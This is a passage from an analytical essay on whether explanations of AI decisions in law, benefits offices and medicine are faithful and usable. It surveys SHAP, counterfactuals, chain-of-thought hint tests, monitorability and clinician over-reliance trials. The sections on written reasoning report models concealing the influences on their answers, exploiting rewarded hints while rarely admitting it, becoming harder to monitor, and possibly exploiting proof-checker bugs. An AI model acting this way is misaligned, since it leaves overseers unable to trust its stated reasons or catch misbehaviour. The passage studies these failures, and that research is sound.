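Even if nobody disputed the credits, they would not show whether the office was legally entitled to count A. If A were a second nationality instead of a gap in the records, and the four estimates stayed the same, SHAP would still credit A with 0.30, because its formula uses only the model's estimates. The credits also don't show whether A predicts invalid claims, because the calculation never compares the estimates with actual outcomes. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) says a justification should connect the facts of the case to the relevant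 legal and contractual provisions through a chain of argument that the affected person and a supervisory body can examine. Someone at the office would have to supply all of that separately.

Babic and colleagues dismiss both LIME and SHAP as rationalisations, because each constructs one way the features could have added up to the observed score. They argue that such methods are presented as giving motivating reasons but give normative ones at most. This seems slightly too harsh on SHAP. A carefully calculated SHAP credit shows how the model responds when it gains or loses a piece of information, which is real evidence of what influenced the score, though it does not describe the steps inside the model.

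### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to a person's record that would have reversed the decision, such as "had your income been €3,000 higher, we would have approved the loan". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed the method in 2017, and the EU Court of Justice suggested something similar in *Dun & Bradstreet*. An applicant can understand the explanation without mathematics, and anyone with access to the model can check it by entering the new figure.

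To find the smallest change, someone must decide whether €3,000 more income is a smaller change than two more years in the same job, and that decision determines which explanation the applicant receives. The statement also gives no reason why €3,000 should matter. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) cites broader criticisms. Taylor argues that explanations of algorithms can miss the factors that made the difference, and Grote and Paulo argue that reading them correctly takes statistical and specialist knowledge that most people lack.

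### Whether these explanations can show that a decision was wrong

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) ask whether a person could use such explanations to overturn a decision. They start from Selbst and Barocas's idea that an explanation can expose a mistake by clashing with common sense, then prove that this clash shows only that the model is wrong somewhere near the person's case.

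Suppose a counterfactual shows that the office would have approved the man if the gap in his records had been seven months instead of eight. Most people would think such similar claims deserve the same answer. If they are right, one of the two answers must be wrong, but it could be the approval. They may also be mistaken that the answers should match. A bank can properly refuse a 17-year-old and lend to an otherwise identical 18-year-old, because only the adult can make a binding contract.

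The proof for LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan raises the chance of approval. This implies that some of the model's estimates for similar applicants are probably wrong, but only if LIME fits the model closely, and the errors may be too small to change any decision. Nearly every model makes some mistakes, so a bank would have little reason to reverse a refusal on this evidence.

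Freiesleben and colleagues recommend giving people three other kinds of evidence. One comes from training many equally good models on the same data. Suppose an office trains 100 of them, and 70 would refuse the man the allowance while 30 would approve it. Either the 70 or the 30 are wrong, so a model that the office picked at random had at least a 30% chance of being wrong about him. That 30% is only a minimum, because all 100 models may have learned the same mistake from the office's past refusals.

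People should also be able to see the data about themselves and run the model again with corrected values. They should be able to submit facts the model never considered, too, as a student accused of cheating might submit her early drafts. This last kind of evidence is the most useful to the benefits claimant, because it lets him explain the gap in his records. The researchers say the GDPR arguably already gives people rights to all three kinds of evidence, but they accept that training extra models and answering every submission would be expensive.

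These proofs concern accuracy, and the researchers deliberately set aside discrimination and other ethical objections. A decision can be unlawful even if the prediction behind it is correct. If the Dutch tax authority had told parents that a second nationality had raised their risk scores, the parents would have had a strong complaint without proving anything about fraud rates. Such explanations are therefore better at revealing a forbidden reason than a mistaken prediction.

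### What explanations are supposed to do

In *Lost in Translation*, Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023) test explainable AI against the four purposes they identify for giving reasons in law: improving decisions, respecting the autonomy of the people affected, giving them a fair procedure, and strengthening the authority of the institution. They argue that explainable AI largely fails at the first three and is very good at the fourth.

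Knowing that people will read their reasons can make judges more careful, but a model is under no such pressure, so having to produce an explanation does not improve its predictions. The three scholars also doubt that a machine-generated explanation really acknowledges a person as an agent. They think it does little for fair procedure, because it is not an explanation in the legal sense, yet it can still make people trust the system. They consider this combination dangerous because people may trust the system without good reason.

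Their argument about pressure is strongest for fully automated decisions, because a human who signs a decision letter still knows that a tribunal may read it. Explanations can also put pressure on the people who build a model. An engineer who sees that SHAP assigns a lot of credit to telephone applications may remove that feature before the office uses the model. Experiments can test whether explanations make people trust AI advice too much.

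### Written reasoning and the hint test

Language models can give reasons in ordinary sentences, and many now write out a chain of thought before they answer. Unlike a post hoc explanation, which comes after the decision, a chain of thought can affect the answer, because each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. But the model can also arrive at the answer some other way and write reasoning that leads to it but did not produce it.

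*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two paths from the prompt to the answer, one through the written reasoning and one around it. For the reasoning to be faithful, it must contain everything in the prompt that mattered to the answer, and the model must use that reasoning to reach the answer. Researchers can test whether the model uses its reasoning by changing the text. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them, then checked whether the answers changed. The effect varied greatly by task.

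Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning omits something that influenced its answer by adding a hint to the prompt. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B. Then they ask again with an added line saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, which is wrong. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, because the rest of the prompt is the same. They then check whether the written reasoning mentions the professor. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers for which the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

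*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether models acknowledge hints that change their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hints tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged them, so a reader could not take thoroughness as a sign that the stated reasons were the real ones. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded models for answers that matched misleading hints. The models learned to exploit the hints but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

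In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the hint test on twelve models whose weights anyone can download. He asked each model 498 questions, with and without six kinds of hint, and found 10,276 cases in which a model had switched to the suggested wrong answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size predicted the rate poorly.

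The models acknowledged some kinds of hint much more often than others. When the prompt gave an answer supposedly obtained from an unauthorised look at the answer key, they acknowledged it 79.4% of the time. They acknowledged the professor's opinion 53.9% of the time, and a claim that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time. This is a concern for courts and benefits offices, because their files are full of experts' opinions and earlier decisions.

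The percentages also depend on the test method. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints 74.8% of the time in Young's experiment and 39% in Anthropic's, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit, the model had changed or his definition of acknowledgment was broader. Classifying the same 10,276 answers a second way raised his overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. The results support the claim that written reasoning often omits an influence better than they support any exact rate.

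Young then searched for words related to the hints, both in the models' reasoning and in the final answers that users see. These words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A keyword search is a crude measure, but a gap this large suggests that an office keeping only the final recommendation may be discarding the only written trace of what influenced the model.

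A hint test finds only the influences that researchers think of planting, and they would plant a hint about telephone applications only if they already suspected that these mattered. The test does show how to read a chain of thought, however. A bad reason that appears in the text is strong evidence against a decision, but its absence does not clear the decision. Suppose a model refuses 200 claims, and applying by telephone influenced 100 of the refusals. If the reasoning mentions the telephone in 70 of those 100 and in none of the others, the telephone still influenced 30 of the 130 refusals that don't mention it, or 23%. If the reasoning mentions it in only 25, the telephone influenced 75 of the 175 that don't, or 43%.

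### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues measured how well models perform without writing any reasoning and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at reasoning without writing it down, and some changes to a model's architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models could both increase a model's control over its written reasoning.

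The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for how much an observer can learn from a chain of thought, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor this way. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles further evidence that models get better at reasoning without writing it out as they get better at predicting text. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a December 2026 report from the British government's AI Security Institute, pre-release tests of new models indicate that several properties that let observers catch misbehaviour are weakening.

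The trend has already affected a model on the market. *astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes documentation in which OpenAI reports that its Astra model's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that a model that reasons in human language has some tendency to reason as people do, and that without this constraint its reasoning may drift into forms people would find harder to understand.

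The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning helps predict its output. Researchers had deliberately made the reasoning of three models less revealing, and the extra training helped in every case. But reasoning that predicts the output can still be incomplete. If a model always wrote that the medical evidence was weak before refusing a claim, its reasoning would predict the refusal even if the telephone had caused it.

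Imperfect reasoning can also be worth reading. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that watching a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than watching only its actions and answers. But catching misbehaviour is easier than explaining a refusal, because a monitor has to notice only one suspicious sentence, while the claimant needs to know everything that counted heavily against him.

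### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also record a model's internal activity, the numbers in its layers, as it processes a prompt and try to match patterns in that activity to concepts such as a missing medical record. A common tool is a probe, a small statistical model that learns to predict something from the activity. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) applies probes to planted hints. The researchers selected questions that a model got wrong alone but right after the user tentatively suggested the answer, and kept the cases in which its reasoning never mentioned the suggestion. They then removed the suggestion from the text and looked for signs in the model's internal activity that the reasoning was not genuine.

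A successful probe shows that the model contains some information, but not that the information affected its answer. Researchers have to intervene to establish that. If they suppress the pattern that seems to represent a gap in the records and the recommendation changes from refusal to approval, they have good evidence that the pattern affected the recommendation. Such interventions are probably the closest anyone can come to finding a model's motivating reason.

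In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used such methods to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the total while another computed the last digit, and together they produced the correct answer, 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, its reply described the standard school method of adding the units and carrying the one. That method is valid, but it did not match the process the researchers had found inside the model.

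A benefits tribunal cannot yet rely on evidence of this kind. Lindsey's team reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Researchers also label the patterns by interpretation, so one they call "gap in records" might respond equally to signs of poverty. Outsiders need access to the model's internals to gather this evidence, and many suppliers refuse it. Freiesleben and colleagues expect that even good internal evidence would not be enough to overturn a decision, because knowing how a model reached its answer does not establish whether the answer was correct.

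### The charge of a double standard

People's accounts of their own decisions are unreliable too. In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them.

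Nisbett and Wilson also compared people's explanations of their own behaviour with guesses by outsiders who had read only a description of the situation. The explanations and guesses were often very similar, and Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people frequently explain themselves by asking what would plausibly cause someone to act that way, without observing their own minds. The federal judges in the war crimes experiment, who were swayed by sympathy but wrote about precedent, fit this account well.

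John Zerilli and his colleagues argue that critics of AI apply a double standard. They point out that when an official explains a decision, she usually chooses the most important of three or four factors and defends it in a few lines. Nobody expects her to reveal the mental processes behind the decision, and she could not do so. Yet many proposals for explainable AI would require systems to reveal their internal workings. In 2018 a House of Lords committee suggested that regulators should be able to require more transparent kinds of AI in fields such as medicine and law, even if those systems were less powerful and accurate. Zerilli and his colleagues support a right to an explanation, but think it should require only the kind of practical reasons that people give one another.

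The psychological evidence does not show that people always invent their reasons. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their thoughts much more accurately if they speak while working on a problem than if they explain themselves later. A benefits officer who notes each answer as she works through a checklist can probably explain her decision fairly accurately. She is less likely to notice that she read the file unsympathetically because she was tired.

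Institutions also have long experience of how human reasoning goes wrong. Because people favour relatives and those who pay them, judges must withdraw from cases in which they have an interest, and officials must declare gifts. Nobody knows as much about how language models go wrong, and their mistakes can depend on details that would not influence any person. An official who lies about her reasons can lose her job, and once she has given a reason, others can hold her to it in the next case. But a supplier can replace a model next month with one that treats the same facts differently.

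Metikoš and Van Domselaar point out that a model repeats its errors in every office that uses it, which is another argument for a stricter standard. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues more generally that developers must not gain capability by giving up scrutability. The most practical argument is that models are much easier to test than human officers. For a few pounds, an office can run the same claim through a model a thousand times, with and without the telephone application, whereas it cannot make an officer forget a file and read it again.

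These arguments support stricter testing more than they support requiring readable models. Zerilli and his colleagues are right that seeing a model's billions of numbers would help few claimants, and that banning opaque models could leave decisions to people who are less accurate and no better at explaining themselves. Their argument is much weaker against a requirement to check whether the stated reasons match what changes the result. Institutions would test people this way if they could, and to some extent they can. An office could give two groups of officers the same file, altering only how the claimant applied, and compare the refusal rates. The comparison would show whether a telephone application affects the officers' decisions as a group, but not whether it affected the decision of the officer who signed this man's letter.

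## What explanations do to the people who receive them

Even an explanation that matches what a model did is useful only if somebody can act on it. The benefits officer needs it to spot a bad recommendation, and the man with the spinal injury needs it to decide whether to object and on what grounds. Experiments with both kinds of reader have had fairly discouraging results, especially on whether professionals who can see an AI system's reasons will catch its mistakes.

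### Clinicians and a biased model

The best-known test of that hope is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). The researchers recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read short case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They judged two cases unaided and six with a model's predictions. In three of those six, the model was deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the model.

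Working alone, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change in percentage points when they had a model's help.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered only about two of the eleven points of accuracy that clinicians lost with the biased models, and a difference that small could be due to chance. This is surprising because the heatmaps exposed the fault. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows an X-ray on which the model had highlighted bones instead of the lungs. Bone density is a clue to age. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, which the patient did not have. The FDA wants doctors to be able to review the basis of a recommendation, but these clinicians could see part of that basis and it hardly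 helped.

The trial is several years old and covers one kind of explanation. Its margin of error is wide enough that heatmaps might have recovered more than half of the loss, or made it slightly worse. Each clinician saw only three biased predictions, which is probably too few to learn a model's habits. But a smaller test with specialists had a similar result. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with an explanation as well. The last increase was not statistically significant, and it could reflect another look at the scan, since the surgeons went through the three conditions in that order.

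Wrong advice can mislead doctors badly even without an explanation to make it persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, describes an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

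*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology in which the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. Pathologists did worse with its help in 32 readings, and only 12 of those met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting the model's error. A hospital could reasonably accept that level of risk if the model did about as well for each group of patients.

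### Language models and their sources

Newer trials use language models, which give advice in fluent prose. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises one in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the suggestions for one group. That group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, even though only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT. The course evidently did not make them immune to the errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so nobody can tell whether the course helped.

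Many people regard citations as the main safeguard against a language model's mistakes, because a doctor can check them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how doctors use these citations. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After answering each question, they saw a language model's answer and the passages it cited from guidelines and textbooks. They rated whether each passage supported the model's answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician did worse.

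In the 48 cases where the physician had been right and the model was wrong, physicians who thought that at least one passage supported the model gave up the right answer 15 times out of 23. Those who thought that none did gave it up only 2 times out of 25. No passage can really have established a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues suspect that a passage about the relevant disease or drug looked like proof when it was only on the same subject.

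Twenty-three cases are very few, and the researchers did not control which passages looked convincing. A physician who already doubted her answer may have rated the passages more generously, in which case her doubt explains the switch better than the citation does. To test this, researchers would have to randomly give right and wrong answers a supporting citation, an irrelevant one or none. But the study also required physicians to rate every passage, which a doctor between patients would rarely do, so reliance in ordinary use could be worse.

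Officials may respond differently from doctors. In 2023 the political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published experiments on whether people follow an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. The 1,345 Dutch civil servants in one experiment did not. But that experiment took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, when Dutch officials had unusually good reasons to distrust algorithms.

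### Explanations that people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations often fail because they improve a decision only to the extent that they help the person verify the answer. Suppose an AI system reports that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the system or solve the maze herself. If the system also draws the path, she can trace it in a few seconds and reject it if it crosses a wall. Checking a path is faster than finding one, as with many hard problems in computer science. The check can confirm the answer but can't refute it, because a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is no other way out.

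Unlike that path, most explanations don't let the reader check the answer. If a model highlights the words that led it to classify a film review as positive, the reader learns something about the model but still has to read the review to know whether the classification is right. A model can also reach a wrong answer for a plausible reason, or a right answer for a bad reason.

Fok and Weld collected results for 29 tasks from earlier experiments and asked whether people and AI together did better than either did alone. The combination did better in all five tasks where the explanation let people check the AI's answer. It did not do better in 21 of the other 24, including decisions about pretrial detention and lending. In the remaining three it did, but it also did better when people saw only the recommendation and a confidence score. The neatness of this pattern is a reason for some caution,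 because Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed checking, and the results were already public by then.

Still, the theory fits the benefits office well. If the model cites a line on page four of the doctor's report that records the man dressing without help, the officer can read that line in context. If the model's output shows instead that a gap in his records added 0.30 to his score, she can confirm that the gap exists but still won't know whether he can put on his shoes. The dermatology study complicates this, because a citation can look like a way to check an answer even when judging whether the passage settles the question takes nearly as much skill as answering it.

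On this theory, an explanation's faithfulness matters little for a single decision. If page four settles the claim, the officer does not need to care whether the model relied on it. This is persuasive from the officer's perspective, but the man also has an interest in knowing what actually influenced the model, because one of those influences may be unlawful.

Fok and Weld also object to calling reliance inappropriate just because the advice turned out to be wrong. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI system 99.999% of the time, following the system is sensible even when it errs. By that standard, some of the dermatologists who abandoned correct answers behaved reasonably, since the model was more accurate than they were on average. But this defence is awkward for an officer whose job is to catch the model's errors, because her review protects almost nobody if she should nearly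 always follow the model.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, makes people think before they can rely on the AI. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, report that it reduces overreliance more than explanations alone do, citing a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues. In that experiment, 199 people recruited online chose ingredients to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to make their own choice before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These three groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who got the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

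Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's does not fully protect doctors from being swayed by it. The dermatologists had all done this, and many still abandoned their answers when the model's citations looked good. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors received an AI opinion either at the start or as a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but the trial did not show that doctors and AI together diagnosed better than the AI alone.

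If officers in a benefits office record a provisional decision before they open the model's recommendation, the office will also know how often the recommendation changes their minds. But an officer with forty files has to read each one properly before seeing the recommendation, and the office probably bought the model to save that time.

### Readers of a visible chain of thought

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that a chain of thought is dangerous for the same reason that it looks like the ideal explanation, which is that it resembles someone working through a problem. They base this on earlier research and ran no experiment of their own. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" encourage readers to see the model as something that thinks. That alone doesn't make them defer to it, since people wouldn't let just anyone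 calculate a drug dose. They defer when they also believe that the model knows more than they do. They may then credit it with untested abilities, for example by assuming that a model that detects pneumonia well must be good at diagnosis in general.

Lack and colleagues would actively discourage people from asking models for reasons. They cite an earlier study in which some participants saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

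The experimental evidence is more mixed than that recommendation suggests. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) assigned 25 high school graduates to each of five conditions. Each participant saw a model's answers to eight science and mathematics problems from a very hard Indian entrance examination. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

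| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought persuade people whether or not the answer is correct, but their figures only partly support this. Seeing the chain of thought made people more willing to accept right answers but not wrong ones. An argument written solely to defend the answer raised acceptance of wrong answers, but only by about four percentage points. Showing arguments on both sides had the best result with wrong answers, but each percentage rests on roughly a hundred judgments, so the difference between 54% and 47% is about seven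 judgments and could easily be due to chance.

Participants rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, although a different model had written it afterwards. They rated the chain of thought as helpful only 56.5% of the time. When they found a chain of thought helpful, they accepted the answer more often than when they found it unhelpful (87% of the time versus 36%), but judged correctly less often (56% versus 67%).

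These people faced problems too hard for them, so they resemble a claimant trying to understand a statistical explanation more than a surgeon reading about backs. Expertise seems to matter. Lack and colleagues cite experiments on skin diagnoses in which laypeople who saw AI explanations, some written by language models, showed more automation bias, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

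### People who lose in court

The person affected by a decision must instead choose whether to fight it. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, reports research on this choice by University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. The researchers asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

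Explanations raised confidence in the reliability of the process from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale, and emotional trust from 2.72 to 3.60. Intention to appeal was 5.26 among people given no explanation, 4.46 among those told how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those told how it had reached its recommendation. A feeling of respect accounted for most of the link between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, thinks an explanation signals that the court takes people's concerns seriously.

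Whether a court with a long backlog should welcome these results depends on who stops appealing. Suppose a court rejects 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly, and 40% of the losing claimants appeal. That produces 40 justified appeals and 360 unjustified ones. Now suppose an explanation reassures everyone equally, and the rate drops to 30%. The court hears 90 fewer unjustified appeals, but 10 more people are left with a wrong ruling. A better explanation might show people whether they have a case, so that 25% of those who rightly lost appeal and 70% of those who wrongly lost do. The total is then 295 appeals, close to the 300 under the reassuring explanation, but 70 of them are justified instead of 30.

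Averages for trust and intention to appeal cannot distinguish these outcomes, because they combine sound and mistaken rulings. Worryingly, a general account of how the software works lowered the intention to appeal nearly as much as an account of the recommendation itself, even though the general account gives a litigant almost nothing to dispute. This suggests that people were responding more to the courtesy of being given an explanation than to its content.

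The participants had not really lost anything, and what people say they would do is a weak guide to how they would respond to a real ruling with a deadline and legal fees. Even so, the finding could tempt a benefits office to try two versions of its refusal letter and keep the one that produced fewer appeals, without anyone meaning to mislead claimants. Where appeals mostly succeed, as they reportedly did for the few patients who challenged UnitedHealth's refusals, such a letter would mainly keep wrong refusals from being corrected.

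### Whether people would give up accuracy for reasons

Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning*, surveyed 150 Americans about three imaginary AI systems. The first could not explain itself accurately. The other two explained themselves truthfully, but one reasoned in ways that might feel foreign, while the other reasoned as a thoughtful, informed person would. Clear majorities preferred the humanlike system in 5 of 16 fields, including bail, the allocation of medical resources and military targeting. People were least likely to care when the task was forecasting the weather or scheduling a meeting. For self-driving cars and kidney transplants, most called accuracy essential, and more than half called truthful explanations essential or very desirable.

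Keswani and colleagues told participants that the three systems were equally accurate, so choosing the humanlike one meant giving up no accuracy. People answer differently when the system that gives reasons is less accurate. In 2021 Sabine van der Veer and colleagues reported on two British citizens' juries, each with 18 members who heard evidence over five days and then chose between more accurate and more explainable systems. The jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy for recruitment and criminal justice. Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues found in 2022 that people liked systems they could interpret but mostly put accuracy first when they had to choose.

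The jurors' distinction is sensible. A stroke patient mainly wants the right treatment, and doctors will soon find out whether it worked. Someone refused bail may never be able to show that he would have returned to court, so the reasons are nearly all he has to argue with. But thirty-six people are too few to base national policy on, and even if a majority would accept unexplained decisions, that would not settle what a court owes the person who loses.

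### Feeling informed, deciding better and being able to challenge

Researchers often report that explanations "work" or "fail" after measuring only one of several effects. A letter from the benefits office could have any one of these effects without the others. A warm paragraph about how carefully the office tests its model might leave the man feeling well informed, but it would not help the officer decide or help him object. Citing the line on page four of his doctor's report would help her decide, if she looked it up. A blunt statement that the eight-month gap counted against him might lower his trust in the office and give her no information about his back, but it would let him reply that he had moved house.

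Researchers can use a questionnaire to measure whether people feel informed, but to find out whether people decide better, they have to compare decisions with known answers. Chanda and colleagues recommend reporting separately the cases in which the person and the AI disagree and the AI is wrong. A rise in average accuracy can hide the errors that a human reviewer is there to catch. Chanda and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies of language models in healthcare, more than 95% of which used accuracy as the main measure.

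The ability to challenge a decision gets the least attention. Ankolekar proposes judging explanations in medicine by whether patients can use them. Ankolekar also notes that between 22% and 58% of EU citizens report difficulty with the health information they need. More technical detail may only lead such patients to defer to the doctor. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) add in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people deciding whether to contest a decision need to know what the system is for, how the institution uses it and how it weighs their data.

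None of these experiments measured whether an explanation helped anyone successfully challenge a decision. Researchers could test this directly by giving people refusal letters based on a file with a planted mistake, such as a page from someone else's medical records, and varying the explanation. They could then count how many people found the mistake and wrote an appeal that a tribunal would allow.

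## Checking advice that no one can fully understand

People can sometimes check an answer without knowing how it was found. Someone told that the square root of 1,522,756 is 1,234, for example, can multiply 1,234 by itself. If advice came with a check like that, a judge or an official could rely on it even if every explanation of it were unfaithful or too hard to follow.

### A proof of 17 million lines

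On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on has a real part of exactly one half. The zeros are the inputs at which the function equals zero, and they determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, without a readable paper. At five seconds a line, reading it full-time would take nearly twelve years.

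*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this by confirming that each step follows from earlier steps or from a few accepted axioms. It works the same way whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker took under 28 minutes to check the entire proof.

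The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. It applied four tests from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post the mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote eight days before Alpöge's announcement. Under these tests, the formal statement must mean what mathematicians mean by the theorem, the code must compile, it must prove that statement and not a similar one, and the proof must not depend on a bug in the checker.

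Buzzard shows how the formal statement can go wrong with two lines of Lean that appear to express Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The code compiles, but the statement is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Such a mistake was less likely with the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics, already contained a statement of it that experts had examined. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described that work more than a year before Alpöge's release, so he could not have chosen a wording to suit his proof. Two separate programs confirmed that he had proved exactly that statement.

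Bugs in the checker were a concern. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a run of them in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the requested proof, though Breitner had never seen an agent do this unless told to. Breitner's own checker, con-leche, comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false proof, assuming that ordinary set theory is sound. It accepted Alpöge's proof, as did several checkers written by other people in different programming languages.

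Every checker still runs on compilers and chips that nobody has fully verified. *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) mentions the 1994 Pentium flaw, which made a popular processor get some divisions wrong. But dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof on their own machines, and a hardware fault would have had to affect all those machines in the same way to go unnoticed. These checkers are far more independent than two language models trained on much of the same text.

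### What the check leaves to people

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, separate whether a proof is valid, which a machine can check, from whether the formal statement means what people intended. They argue that no program can settle the second question alone, because it would need a formal version of the intended meaning to compare with the statement, and somebody would then have to judge whether that version was right.

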